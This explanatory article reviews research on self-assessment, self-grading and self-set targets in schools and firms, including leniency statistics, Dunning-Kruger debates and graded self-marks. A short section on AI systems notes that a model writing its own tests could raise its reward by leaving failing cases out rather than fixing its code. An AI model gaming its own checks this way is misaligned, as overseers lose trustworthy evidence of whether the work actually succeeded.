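# Self-assessment and self-set targets in education and at work, and what they teach about AI systems that write their own criteria

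## What are self-assessment and self-set targets?

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of the quality of their own work, with or without a mark. A self-set target is a level of performance that a person chooses and then has to reach. Schools and universities ask students for self-assessments, and employers ask their staff for both, usually once a year or once a quarter. In each case, someone with a stake in the result supplies part of the evidence for it. Researchers in education, psychology and accounting have studied for decades how this affects the evidence.

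Self-assessment is a loose term. Andrade (2019), in *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment*, lists activities that go by the name, including rating a story one has just told with a happy or sad face, guessing how many answers on a mathematics test were right, and keeping a reflective journal. In her own classroom studies, pupils received a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring work, often with weights. They underlined a phrase such as "clearly states an opinion" in blue, then underlined their opinion in their draft in the same blue. A pupil who found nothing to underline wrote a reminder to fix this in the final version. The self-assessment involved no mark, although Andrade did look at the scores the finished assignments received.

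Self-grading is self-assessment in which students give their own work a mark. Boud, Lawson and Thompson (2013) studied a web-based system at the University of Technology, Sydney, that let students mark themselves on each criterion of each assignment throughout their degree. Tutors marked the same work.

In the workplace version, self-appraisal, employees rate their own job performance. A ward nurse might rate her record-keeping from 1 to 5 on a form before her annual review, and her supervisor then fills in the same form. Fletcher (1986), in *The Effects of Performance Review in Appraisal*, thought this might be a more robust way to discuss performance than criticism from the manager. That claim is about the discussion and doesn't address whether the nurse's rating is accurate.

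A self-set target is one that a person sets for their own work before starting it. *3 uneasy look at performance appraisal* (Schenck, 2021) summarises a 1957 article in which the management theorist Douglas McGregor proposed that subordinates set their own targets for the next six months. McGregor argued that people work well without close supervision if they find the work fulfilling. Under his proposal, a sales representative might write down in January that she will sign twenty new customers by the end of June.

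### Choosing, doing and scoring

Any assessment involves three jobs: choosing the criterion or the target level, doing the work, and scoring it. The practices differ in how many of these jobs one person does.

| Practice | Who chooses the criterion or level | Who does the work | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examination | Teacher | Student | Teacher |
| Self-grading with the teacher's rubric | Teacher | Student | Student |
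| Self-appraisal on the employer's form | Employer | Employee | Employee |
| Self-set sales target | Employee | Employee | The firm's sales records |

Real arrangements often combine self-assessment with some choice over the criteria. In two of Andrade's studies, pupils read a model paper and helped write the criteria before they assessed their drafts.

Choosing the criterion can do as much damage as scoring, though scoring is the job that arouses suspicion. George Strauss, then associate dean of the business school at Berkeley, gave an example in *Management by Objectives* (Strauss, 1972). A laboratory director wanted to raise his laboratory's professional prestige. Because prestige is hard to measure, he set a target for the number of papers read at professional meetings and pressed his staff to write them. The laboratory met the target, and the count was accurate, but the papers were so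 poor that its prestige fell. This is an example of inflation, which here means a rise in marks, or in targets met, without a matching rise in performance.

Self-assessment can be formative, meaning that it serves learning, or summative, meaning that it produces a result that counts. Some teachers ask pupils to hold up a green, yellow or red card to show how well they have understood a lesson, and slow down if they see a lot of red. This is formative, and pupils would probably show fewer red cards if red lowered their marks. Andrade holds that self-assessment should always be formative and that it is "almost pointless" without a chance to correct the work, though a colleague persuaded her that the summative kind exists and needs a place in any definition. She classes self-grading as summative, but a self-grade can be either, depending on how it is used. A student who gives her draft 6 out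 of 10 and then rewrites it has used the mark formatively, while the same 6 on her transcript is summative.

### Leniency and agreement

Researchers assess self-judgements by comparing them with someone else's, usually a teacher's or supervisor's. They measure two things that are easily confused. Leniency is how much higher the self-judgements are on average. Agreement is the correlation between the two sets of judgements, or how closely they put people in the same order. It runs from +1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly the reverse order).

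Suppose a teacher gives five students 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the students then mark themselves in one of three ways.

| Marks | Students 1 to 5 | Average | Leniency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | | |
| Everyone adds a point | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | +1 |
| Reverse order | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Everyone drifts to the middle | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 6 | 0 | +1 |

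If *t* is a teacher's mark, *s* is a self-mark and a bar denotes the average, then leniency is s̄ − t̄, and agreement is Σ(s − s̄)(t − t̄) divided by √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²). In the reverse-order class, the teacher's marks differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the students' self-marks differ from theirs by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The products add up to −10 and the divisor is 10, so agreement is −1.

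A class can therefore show no leniency on average and still assess itself badly. If the students' marks for themselves reverse their true order, the average is still right, but the weakest student has given himself the top mark. If everyone adds a point, every mark is wrong, but the order is right, and a teacher who knew about the extra point could subtract it. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. A scholarship committee needs the right order, while an examiner with a pass mark needs the marks to be at the right level. Falchikov and Boud (1989) made much the same distinction between absolute and relative judgements of performance in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies).

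In the last row of the table, leniency is zero and agreement is perfect, but the weakest student has overrated himself by a point and the strongest has underrated herself by a point. Averages and correlations don't show these errors, which appear only when you look at the weak and strong students separately.

Studies use different marking scales, so researchers convert differences into effect sizes to compare them. An effect size (written *d*, or *g* after a slight correction for small samples) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely marks spread around their average. The teacher's five marks have a standard deviation of about 1.58, so a leniency of one point is an effect size of 1/1.58, or 0.63. If every mark were multiplied by ten, the leniency would be ten points, but the effect size would still be 0.63. By a common rule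 of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But the effect size also depends on how widely the marks spread. In a class whose marks ran only from 5.8 to 6.2, the same one-point leniency would produce an effect size above 6.

All of this assumes that the outside judge is right. Guest and Riegler, who report in *Knowing HE standards* that most undergraduates overrate themselves, point out that such comparisons assume the tutor's mark is valid and reliable. That assumption has long been doubtful. A 1922 letter in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *On the Reliability of Examination Markings*, discussed a group of teachers whose marks for the same mathematics paper ranged from 28 to 92, though one might expect closer agreement in mathematics.

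Errors in the teacher's marks affect the two measures differently. If a teacher marks one point too low, students who judge their work accurately will look one point too lenient. If a teacher marks inconsistently, agreement falls however well the students judge. For example, if the teacher's marks correlate at 0.8 with the true quality of the work, the marks of students who knew that quality exactly would still correlate with the teacher's at only 0.8. If students judged as well as the teacher but made unrelated errors, the correlation would be 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). A moderate correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that students judge poorly.

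Output figures in firms contain errors too, though they look more reliable than marks. Strauss observed that when a firm judges its managers by a few figures, luck alone can put a poor manager ahead of a good one.

### How the practices arose

According to *Student self-assessment* (Nieminen and Boud, 2025), a review of 28 earlier reviews, the first reported study of whether students could estimate the marks their teachers would give them was by F. C. Sumner in 1932. Many similar studies followed. Nulty (2011) notes that a 1989 review tabulated 44 quantitative studies since 1961.

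In the 1970s researchers became interested in whether student marks could replace teachers' marks. Nieminen and Boud give two reasons why the idea failed. Student marks correlated only modestly with teachers' marks, and researchers did not think them accurate enough. Nieminen and Boud consider the second reason more important: when the marks counted, students had a motive to misreport even what they could judge well. Boud argued in 1989 that student marks could still count under some conditions, but little published work took this up.

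Self-assessment survived by changing its purpose. The new argument was that students must learn to judge their own work while they have a tutor, because they won't have one after they graduate. Accuracy still mattered because students who misjudge themselves will study the wrong things. Some researchers in medical education saw the low correlations in their own field and wondered whether people can judge their abilities at all, but few outside medicine shared this doubt. Andrade would now like fewer studies of whether self-marks match other people's and more of how self-assessment helps students learn. That seems right for a teacher who wants better essays, but it is less helpful to an admissions office or an employer who has to rely on the mark.

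Firms came to self-set targets through management by objectives, in which a manager and a superior agree on concrete goals and later judge the results against them. Peter Drucker made the method famous in *The Practice of Management* (1954) but did not claim to have invented it. His *What Results Should You Expect?* traced it in the private sector to the chemical company DuPont after the First World War and to Alfred Sloan's General Motors in the mid-1920s. David's *Management Innovation, a Genealogical Perspective* dates the first use of Drucker's own version to General Electric in 1952. Drucker had the manager write a letter setting out what he took his superior's objectives to be, proposing objectives for himself, and listing the help he would need. The letter became the agreed target only if the superior accepted it.

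McGregor came to the idea because he was dissatisfied with annual ratings, in which critics said the supervisor was "playing God". He wanted people to be judged by standards they had helped to set. By 1972 Strauss had noticed that a subordinate whose success is measured against goals he sets himself may "set his goals just as low as he can". He also thought most of the promised freedom had gone. At the manufacturer 3M, objectives came up from the lowest level with detailed plans, but managers changed them if they did not add up to what top management required.

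The best-known descendant is Objectives and Key Results, or OKRs. John Doerr learned the system from Andy Grove at the chip maker Intel and brought it to Google around 2000. Google's *Set goals with OKRs* describes the routine. A team picks three to five objectives, some from above and some from its own members, and gives each about three measurable key results. At the end of the quarter, each key result gets a grade from 0 to 1.0, and the objective's grade is a rough average of these. A team that promised six new features and launched three would get 0.5 for that key result. The owner of each company-level objective, usually a leader of the relevant team, explains its grade at a company-wide meeting.

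Google expects grades to average 0.6 to 0.7 and treats consistent 1.0s as a sign that the objectives weren't ambitious enough. This makes sense only if nobody is penalized for a 0.6, so *How Google sets goals*, from the company's venture capital arm, GV, advises firms to keep performance evaluations independent of the grades. The scale has also spread to public bodies, and appears in the California Department of Technology's *Setting Objectives*, a guide for state projects.

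### Criteria that an AI system writes for itself

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, a procedure turns the answer into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with a high reward more likely. For years, the procedure relied on tests written by programmers or ratings by people. But a system that can write programs or essays can also write the tests or rubrics used to score them. Self-written criteria are tests, rubrics or tasks written by the same AI system they are used to score.

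An AI system might be asked to write a function that turns a date into a day of the week. It writes the function and ten tests, each a date with the expected answer. A computer runs the tests, eight pass, and the reward is 0.8. Both failures are dates before 1900, which the function handles badly. The system could raise its reward to 1.0 either by fixing the function or by leaving early dates out of its tests.

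Essays and advice have no tests that a computer can run, so the system may write a rubric, with perhaps five points for evidence and three for a clear conclusion, then write an answer and score it against that rubric. Some designs also let the system invent the task. Others have one copy set problems and another solve them, though both copies may share the same blind spots.

A student who picks an easy question has a motive, but a training algorithm can reinforce easier tests without one. It strengthens whichever output scored higher, and the score is the same whether the function got better or the tests got easier.

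## How accurately do students mark their own work when nothing depends on it?

Students who mark their own work are slightly generous on average, and their marks are a rather poor guide to who did better than whom. The broadest evidence comes from León, Panadero and García-Martínez (2023), who pooled 160 articles covering 29,352 participants. Compared with an expert's marks, usually a teacher's, students' own marks showed a leniency of g = 0.206 and an average relationship of z = 0.472. The pool mixes students who had an incentive with students who had none, and overestimates become more likely when the self-mark affects the grade.

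Meta-analysts convert each study's correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) before averaging, because the margin of error of z depends only on the size of the study. The formula for converting z back to a correlation is r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). With z = 0.472, e^(2z) is 2.57, so r is 1.57/3.57, or 0.44.

The average student adds 0.206 standard deviations to their own mark, so the number of points added depends on how widely marks spread. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, for both teachers' marks and self-marks, the average student adds about 0.37 of a point, which a teacher could simply subtract.

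The modest correlation is harder to correct. If a teacher gives two students 5 and 8, their self-marks will differ on average by only 0.44 × 3, or 1.3 points. If marks follow a bell curve, self-marks will put a random pair of students in the teacher's order about 65% of the time (½ + arcsin(r)/π), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Estimating the teacher's marks from self-marks would typically miss by 1.6 points, and giving everyone the class average would miss by 1.8. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent marking by teachers.

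León, Panadero and García-Martínez also examined nine features of the studies that might change the size of the overestimate.

| Feature | Overestimation |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Smaller when students receive it |
| Experience of self-assessment | Smaller with more experience |
| Knowledge of the subject | Smaller with more knowledge |
| Formative purpose | Larger when the assessment is formative |
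| Educational level | Smaller in primary and secondary school |
| Assessment criteria, rubric, incentive, field of knowledge | Not among the conditions that the authors list as reducing it |

The first three results are what one would expect, but the next two are surprising. Students might be expected to overrate themselves least when the exercise serves only their learning, and researchers often describe young children as more optimistic about their own work than older students. But each comparison is between different groups of studies, which may differ in other ways. For example, a formative exercise may come in the middle of a course, when students don't yet know the material. According to the paper, results also varied a lot between studies, and the articles left out crucial details of method. This evidence is a weak basis for concluding that making an exercise summative improves students'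 judgement.

Rubrics may still help students' self-marks rank them more accurately without making the marks less generous, a benefit that an average would hide. In language learning, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and finds a correlation of 0.466, close to the 0.44 above. The presence and form of criteria made a significant difference to the correlation, as did training.

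Falchikov and Boud had found that students' marks agreed more closely with teachers' marks in advanced courses than in introductory ones, which fits the later results on knowledge and experience. Agreement was also closer in science subjects and in better-designed studies. The finding about study design matters most, because it means that researchers caused some of the disagreement themselves, for instance by letting students and teachers use different criteria.

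León, Vallejo and Nelson (2021), in *Variability In The Accuracy Of Self-Assessments*, tried to remove such faults. Their 63 students at the University of Jaén in Spain had practised marking with a rubric during the course. After a final exam of six open questions, each student wrote down an expected mark out of ten. The researchers removed the page with the student's name and self-mark, and the teacher marked the exam with the same rubric. The self-marks averaged 6.75 and the teacher's marks 6.62, with a correlation of 0.66. That is well above the 0.3 to 0.5 cited in the paper for the 1989 reviews, though we can't tell from a single class which precaution helped.

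Students can mark their own work much less accurately when they have no rubric. Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, had 112 psychology students in Madrid write an essay and give it a mark aloud some days later. The correlation between the students' marks and the instructor's was only 0.246. The students gave an average of 6.67 and the instructor 7.01, so the students were, if anything, too harsh.

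The abstract says that most students slightly underestimated themselves, but 48 were roughly accurate, 40 marked themselves too low and 24 too high. The average shortfall of a third of a point is also only borderline statistically significant (two-sided p ≈ 0.058), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The paper suggests that the students were experienced and had no reason to inflate a mark that didn't count. Announcing the mark to a researcher may also have encouraged modesty.

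The researchers then showed the students the instructor's mark and asked them to explain the difference. The most common reason was pessimism about their own work, given by 31 of the 40 students who had marked themselves too low. One, Ana, said she didn't like to praise herself because "then you get bad surprises". Only 8 of the 24 who had marked themselves too high blamed optimism, while 9 said they had missed errors that the instructor caught. The students gave these explanations after seeing the instructor's mark, so the explanations are better evidence of how students think about marking than of what caused the differences.

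### Why weak students seem to overrate themselves

In both Spanish studies, students with low marks overrated their work and students with high marks underrated it. The eight students who failed the Jaén exam gave themselves 1.99 points too many on average, enough to turn a 3.5 into a pass, and the six best gave themselves 0.81 too few. In Madrid, the 44 students with marks below 6 overrated their essays by 1.17 points, and the 30 with marks of 8 or more underrated theirs by 2.02.

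Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this pattern famous in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, asked them how well they had done, and sorted them into quarters by score. The bottom quarter averaged the 12th percentile (ahead of 12% of the others) but put themselves at the 62nd. They attributed this to a dual burden. Recognising a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one, so a student who lacks it makes mistakes and can't see them.

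Critics replied that much of the pattern would appear even if weak students judged themselves as well as strong ones do. One reason is regression to the mean, which means that people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly related to it. Suppose three students all deserve a 6 and know it, but by luck they score 4, 6 and 8. The student who scored 4 seems to overrate himself by two points and the student who scored 8 seems to underrate herself by two, though all three judged themselves correctly.

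Errors in self-judgement also lead weak students to overrate their work and strong students to underrate it. In the Madrid data, the best straight-line prediction of a self-mark rises by 0.16 of a point for every point the instructor gives (the correlation, 0.246, times the ratio of the standard deviations, 1.16/1.82). The line predicts a self-mark of about 6.35 for an essay the instructor marked 5, and about 6.98 for one marked 9. The first is 1.35 points too high and the second 2.02 too low, close to what the researchers saw in their weak and strong groups.

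Kruger and Dunning's figures also depend on most people thinking they are better than average. According to Scientific American, the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the top quarter 68%. By definition, their real averages are 12.5% and 87.5%. The two estimates average 65%, which is 15 points above the true average of 50%. The estimates also rise by only 6 points from the bottom quarter to the top, while real standing rises by 75. This difference raises the bottom quarter's estimate by 34.5 points relative to their real standing and lowers the top quarter's by the same amount. So the bottom quarter overrate themselves by 15 + 34.5 = 49.5 points, and the top quarter underrate themselves by 34.5 − 15 = 19.5. Any group of people who think they are a little above average, and have little idea where they stand, will produce numbers like these.

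The ends of the scale add a further distortion. Suppose students misjudge their scores by ten points, up as often as down. A student who will score 95 out of 100 predicts either 85 or 100, the maximum. Her predictions average 92.5, so she seems too modest. A student who will score 5 predicts either 15 or 0, which averages 7.5, so he seems too confident. A student who will score 50 predicts either 40 or 60, which averages 50.

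Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, tested this idea on 665 students in Moscow who predicted their marks halfway through a statistics exam. A prediction within three points of the real mark earned one bonus point. They left out each year's last exam because students near the pass mark of 25 were choosing predictions that might earn them the missing point. They modelled a prediction as the real mark plus random error, kept within the limits of the scale, and reported a near-perfect fit. They concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artifact and needs no psychological explanation.

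That conclusion looks too strong. Matching the strong students' predictions required setting the typical random error near 30 points, while the real gaps between prediction and mark had a standard deviation of about 13. With errors of 13 points, the limits barely affect a student who scores 30 or 60. The data also give reason for caution in judging leniency. The average prediction stayed between 37.5 and 39.3 in all four years, but the average mark, usually 41 to 43, fell to 33.3 in 2017. Students looked five points too optimistic that year and about three points too pessimistic in the others, mostly because the exam had changed.

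Defenders of the original account point to experiments that regression alone doesn't explain. In one of Kruger and Dunning's later studies, the best students raised their estimates of their own standing after seeing other people's answers, while the weakest learned nothing from the comparison. In another, training in logic led weak students to lower their estimates. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites both studies, along with later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues, as evidence against the regression critique.

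The dispute continues. As Magnus and Peresetsky recount, McIntosh and colleagues found the pattern in movement and memory tasks but rejected poor insight as its cause. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) claims an "empirical refutation" of the dual burden in its subtitle, and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) extends the doubts to another field. The pattern is well supported, but the claim that weak students are especially unable to see their own mistakes is not. The cause matters to teachers because a student who was simply unlucky in an exam may have given herself a more accurate mark than the exam did, while a student who can't see her mistakes needs someone to show them to her.

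### What self-assessment does for learning

Self-assessment can be worth doing even if the marks are wrong. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness*, pooled 98 effect sizes from 26 studies in higher education. The average gain in academic performance was g = 0.455, which would put the average student who self-assessed ahead of about two-thirds of those who did not.

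The gain from self-assessment was larger when teachers or peers also gave feedback on the work, with an effect of 0.664 compared with 0.213 without feedback. The 95% confidence interval for the effect without feedback was −0.07 to 0.50, so self-assessment alone may do nothing. The paper's explanation is that feedback gives students something to compare their own judgement with and exposes hidden biases.

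The 0.664 may overstate the benefit of self-assessment. Part of it may come from feedback, because a student who gets comments on her essay learns from them whether or not she also assesses herself. Six of the 26 studies had no control group and compared students before and after, which can count ordinary progress as a benefit. Of the 98 effects, 26 were negative. Self-grading on its own seems to help less. The paper contrasts its figure with 0.34 in an earlier meta-analysis of self-grading in schools, and suggests that students can guess a grade without ever using the criteria.

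Yan, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analytical review of the effects of self-assessment and peer-assessment interventions*, looked at study habits and feelings instead of marks. Compared with control groups, self-assessment improved learning strategies by g = 0.293 and affective outcomes, such as motivation and confidence, by 0.393. Its effect on cognitive and metacognitive strategies, which include checking one's own understanding, was again much larger with feedback (0.77) than without (0.23).

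The form of the self-assessment mattered too. Written reflections were associated with better general study strategies (0.74, against roughly zero without them), and numerical self-ratings with a larger rise in self-efficacy, the belief that one can do the task (0.45, against 0.09 without them). Greater confidence can both help and harm students who already overrate themselves.

This evidence is weaker than the earlier evidence. The meta-analysis rated 52 of its 75 studies as weak and only three as strong, and it removed outlying results before averaging. With the outliers included, the effect on feelings would have been 0.639. Researchers also usually measured self-efficacy by asking students about themselves, so they were using one self-judgement to evaluate another.

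### Is accuracy the wrong thing to study?

These results give some support to Andrade's wish for fewer studies that compare self-marks with other people's. Such comparisons cover the marks but not the reasons for them. In Madrid, 37 of the 112 students said they had used the same criteria as the instructor and found the same errors, but had arrived at a different mark. If they were right, they already knew what to fix, and their "inaccuracy" would not hinder them when they revised the essay. Another student might give the same mark as the instructor after missing every fault the instructor saw.

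The case for accuracy is still that students who misjudge themselves study the wrong things. Yan, Wang and colleagues agree, arguing that students can direct their own learning only if they have a realistic sense of how they are doing. But they found no statistically significant difference between the effects on performance in studies that had students revise their self-judgements (0.594) and in studies that did not (0.304).

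Neither meta-analysis shows whether the students whose judgement improved also learned more. A trial could test this by giving every student the same feedback on their work, and half of them feedback on their self-marks as well. If that half then marked their own work more accurately but learned no more than the others, accuracy would matter mainly to people who have to rely on the marks.

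## What happens when the mark students give themselves counts?

Once a self-mark counts towards the grade, students gain by raising it. León and colleagues found that students were more likely to overestimate their marks when the marks counted, and Andrade and Du warned in 2007 that the students who care most about grades would give themselves an A. In the courses that researchers and teachers have described, few students do this. Their marks may become less accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than commonly believed. In most of these courses, the teacher could overrule a mark.

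### A course where the self-mark was worth 5%

Reviews often cite a small study from the University of Cádiz in Spain, *Summative self-assessment in higher education* (Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues, 2012). It compared two groups of first-year students training to teach young children, both taught by the same professor in the same semester. Just before the final exam, the students wrote down the mark out of ten that they thought they should receive. This mark made up 5% of the final grade for the 60 students in a course on tutorship and family, but didn't count for the 62 students in educational psychology. The professor finished his own marking before he looked at the students' marks.

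Students' self-marks correlated with the professor's at 0.33 in the course where they didn't count and at only 0.10 in the course where they did. Tejeiro and colleagues had expected students to be more careful when the marks counted. The self-marks ranged from 1.1 points below the professor's to 2.3 above in the first course, and from 2.4 below to 4.1 above in the second, which had all ten of the largest gaps.

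The professor interviewed those ten students. Both those who had marked themselves too high and those who had marked themselves too low said it was difficult to judge their own learning. The first group also mentioned wanting the best possible mark, and the second mentioned stress and a fear of looking selfish. They were explaining themselves to their own professor, although the course was over by then.

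The comparison is weaker than it looks because the students weren't assigned at random and the two groups judged themselves in different subjects, so the subject alone might explain the difference. Chance might also explain it. On the z scale from the previous section, the correlations become 0.344 and 0.099. The difference is 0.245, with a standard error of √(1/57 + 1/59) = 0.186, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the stake had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 19% of the time. Having an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would take about 260 students in each course.

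Students were not clearly more generous to themselves when the mark counted. On average they gave themselves 0.28 points too many when it did and 0.11 too many when it didn't. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the difference between them, 0.17, is smaller than its standard error of 0.22.

The best evidence that the courses differed is that the ten largest gaps were all in the course with the stake. If large gaps were equally likely in both courses, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,800. But this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The gaps had similar standard deviations, 1.29 points with the stake and 1.13 without. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.13 would imply that about nine students without a stake marked themselves more than 1.1 points too low, but none did. The paper also probably misprints a correlation as 0.270, because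 the p-value given would fit 0.027.

Tejeiro and colleagues also report that students with low marks overrated themselves most, especially when the self-mark counted. As with the Madrid essays, the low correlations between self-marks and professors' marks are enough to produce this pattern. Given the spread of the marks, they imply that the gap (self-mark minus professor's mark) correlates with the professor's mark at −0.70 when the self-mark counted and −0.48 when it didn't, almost exactly the values in the paper.

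The stake was also small. Each extra point on the self-mark added 0.05 to the final grade, so a student who deserved a 7 and claimed a 10 would have gained 0.15. At most 8 of the 60 students can have given themselves a 10, since the self-marks averaged 7.72 with a standard deviation of 0.92. If the stake affected the marks, it probably added more noise than inflation.

### Courses where students choose the whole grade

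Some university teachers let students choose the whole grade. *Promoting deep approach to learning and self-efficacy*, by Nieminen, Asikainen and Rämö, describes a seven-week linear algebra course at the University of Helsinki in which a random half of the students sat an exam and the other half graded themselves from 0 (a fail) to 5. Both halves had practised self-assessment twice during the course, using a rubric that described the skills expected for each level. Software calculated a tentative grade from each student's coursework, and the teacher looked into any case where it differed from the self-grade by more than one. Häsä, Rämö and Virtanen, in *Evaluating students' self-assessment in large classes*, compared self-grades with the software's grades for 158 students on a course of the same design.

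In the United States, the practice is often called ungrading. The teacher comments on students' work without marking it, and at the end of the course the students choose their grades. *Ungrading in the Music Theory Classroom* (Orvek, 2024) describes a year of this at Butler University in Indianapolis. Emerson tried it in an online course on ageing at the University of Georgia (*It Honestly Made Me Want to Work Harder*).

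Other teachers have asked students to mark themselves on part of a course. In *The consistency of student self-grading and instructor grading of class participation*, Sledjeski and Claffey asked psychology students what grade they had earned for taking part in class. *Ungrading in organic chemistry* (2024) describes how students at Eckerd College in Florida marked their own short quizzes.

| Course | Self-marks against an outside mark | What the instructor could do |
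|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra, Nieminen and colleagues | 32 students more than one grade away from the software, 14 of them far too high | Settle the 32 cases |
| Linear algebra, Häsä and colleagues | 83% and 82% within one grade of the software on two topics | Dispute a grade that was too far from the software's |
| Music theory, Orvek | No outside mark | Change a grade that a student had obviously not chosen in good faith |
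| Ageing, Emerson | No outside mark | Change a grade after meeting the student (this never happened) |
| Class participation, Sledjeski and Claffey | Correlation of 0.80; 82% within 5 percentage points, 10% lower, 8% higher | Set the grade |
| Chemistry quizzes, *Ungrading in organic chemistry* | Some marks too high, no figures | Re-mark every quiz |

Every instructor in the table could overrule the grades students gave themselves, though Emerson never did. Sledjeski and Claffey's students gave themselves the grades closest to their instructor's, but she decided the final grade, so an inflated self-grade could help a student only by persuading her. They were also grading participation, which is easier to judge than understanding because students know how often they came to class.

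The Helsinki results are the best test of self-grading for a whole course. In *The interplay of informative assessment criteria and continuous feedback*, Tuohilampi, Nieminen and colleagues (2018) surveyed what appears to be the same class as Nieminen and colleagues and counted 183 students who graded themselves. If it was the same class, the 14 students who gave themselves far too high a grade made up about 8%. The teacher had announced at the start that the software would check for obvious cheating, so students chose their grades knowing that someone would compare them with their coursework. Knowing this may have kept the proportion from being larger, but the study had no unchecked group for comparison.

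Agreement within one grade is an easy test when most grades are high. In the class that Häsä and colleagues studied, 73 of the 158 students gave themselves a 5 for their work on matrices. If each student's self-grade were compared with a random classmate's, about 72% of the pairs would be within one grade. Exact matches are more informative. On matrices, 54% of students matched the software's grade exactly, compared with about 33% expected from random pairing, so the students did know something about their own work.

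The students still graded themselves generously. Their grades for matrices were on average 0.45 of a grade above the software's, and 27 students were at least two grades too high. For reading and writing mathematics, the average gap was 0.19 of a grade, and 23 students were at least two grades too high. The gaps might have been larger if the software had not given students feedback on their self-assessments during the course, which gave them some idea of what it would compute.

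The software could also be wrong. Rämö, who taught the course, read all the written work of two students without knowing what grades they had chosen. One had claimed a 5 for matrices and a 3 for reading and writing, where the software gave a 3 and a 1. Rämö gave a 4 and a 3. This student had skipped many tasks, and had shown some knowledge of matrices in problems that the software had filed under other topics. If Rämö had trusted the software, an honest student would have been graded one point lower in matrices and two points lower in reading and writing.

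The half of students randomly assigned to grade themselves reported studying more for understanding and being more confident in their abilities (an effect size of 0.59). The two halves did equally well on their coursework. But students answered the survey after their final assessment, when one half had just sat an exam and the other had just chosen a grade, which could have affected their confidence. The researchers did not compare the two halves' final grades, so we can't tell from the random split whether self-grading raised them.

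The Helsinki students also had unusually little to gain from a high grade. Finnish students can usually retake exams several times, and employers rarely ask for grades. *Learning for yourself, not for the teacher* (Rämö, 2024) describes later versions of the course, including one in which the teacher meets each student in person twice to discuss their progress before the student chooses a grade. Rämö grants that if she were ill, she would want a doctor "who has taken exams and passed them".

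Grades matter more in the United States, where Orvek's students did not all give themselves an A. He compared three courses with the same courses a year earlier, when he had used points.

| Course | Grade A, points | Grade A, self-chosen | Work not handed in, points | Work not handed in, self-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and analysis | 82% | 77% | 5% | 10% |
| Theory 2 | 39% | 49% | 13% | 19% |
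| Theory 4 | 44% | 45% | 14% | 38% |

Orvek was struck by how similar the grades were. But students handed in less work for similar grades, which looks like grade inflation unless they were learning just as much. Orvek thinks that grades based on points never measured learning, so he gives the comparison little weight. The classes were also small, and different students took them each year.

At the end of the spring, some students gave themselves passing grades although they had handed in little work and it was not very good. Orvek met each of them and asked whether they knew enough to move on. They all said yes and promised to review the material over the summer. He let the grades stand, though he admits that this worried him. The following autumn he listed tasks that every student had to complete for a C, the lowest passing grade for music majors, and settled the final grade with each student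 in a short meeting.

The chemistry teachers kept far more control. Students marked their quizzes with a rubric that gave the points but not the answers, and could earn up to two bonus points for corrections and reflections. The teachers then checked both the answers and the marking, which took longer than if they had marked the quizzes themselves. They thought most of the overmarking came from carelessness rather than attempts to cheat, but they did not test this.

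*Ungrading in organic chemistry* took its method from another chemist, Clarissa Sorensen-Unruh, who used it for mid-term exams. She wrote comments on each exam, recorded her own scores privately, and accepted a student's mark if it fell within one standard deviation of hers. If the standard deviation were 15 points, a student she had scored at 66 could claim 80. A 15-point margin is nearly five times the average leniency that León and colleagues found. But students could not see her score, so they didn't know how high a mark she would accept. She was also more likely to give them extra credit the more accurate their marks were.

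Schoolchildren who have practised with a marking scheme can give marks very close to their teacher's. According to the Harvard Gazette, Philip Sadler and Eddie Good taught 101 pupils in four of Good's middle-school science classes to mark tests, to find out whether pupils' marks could replace the teacher's. Their paper, *The Impact of Self- and Peer-Grading on Student Learning* (2006), reports correlations above 0.9 with the teacher's marks, though the weakest pupils tended to inflate their own low scores. Pupils who had marked their own tests also did much better on a surprise retake of the same test, while those who had marked a classmate's gained no more than those who had marked nothing. Marking a school science test leaves less room for disagreement than grading a whole course, so these correlations are weak evidence about whether students could grade themselves for a degree.

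### Why people inflate a little

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave ordinary school tests to thousands of American children to study honesty for *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one of their methods, they collected the papers, secretly copied the answers, and later handed the papers back with a key so that the children could mark their own. They then compared the papers with the copies to see which answers the children had changed. Most children cheated in some situations and not in others, and cheating on one kind of test correlated only weakly (around 0.2) with cheating on another. A teacher who wants to check only the dishonest pupils would therefore have trouble identifying them.

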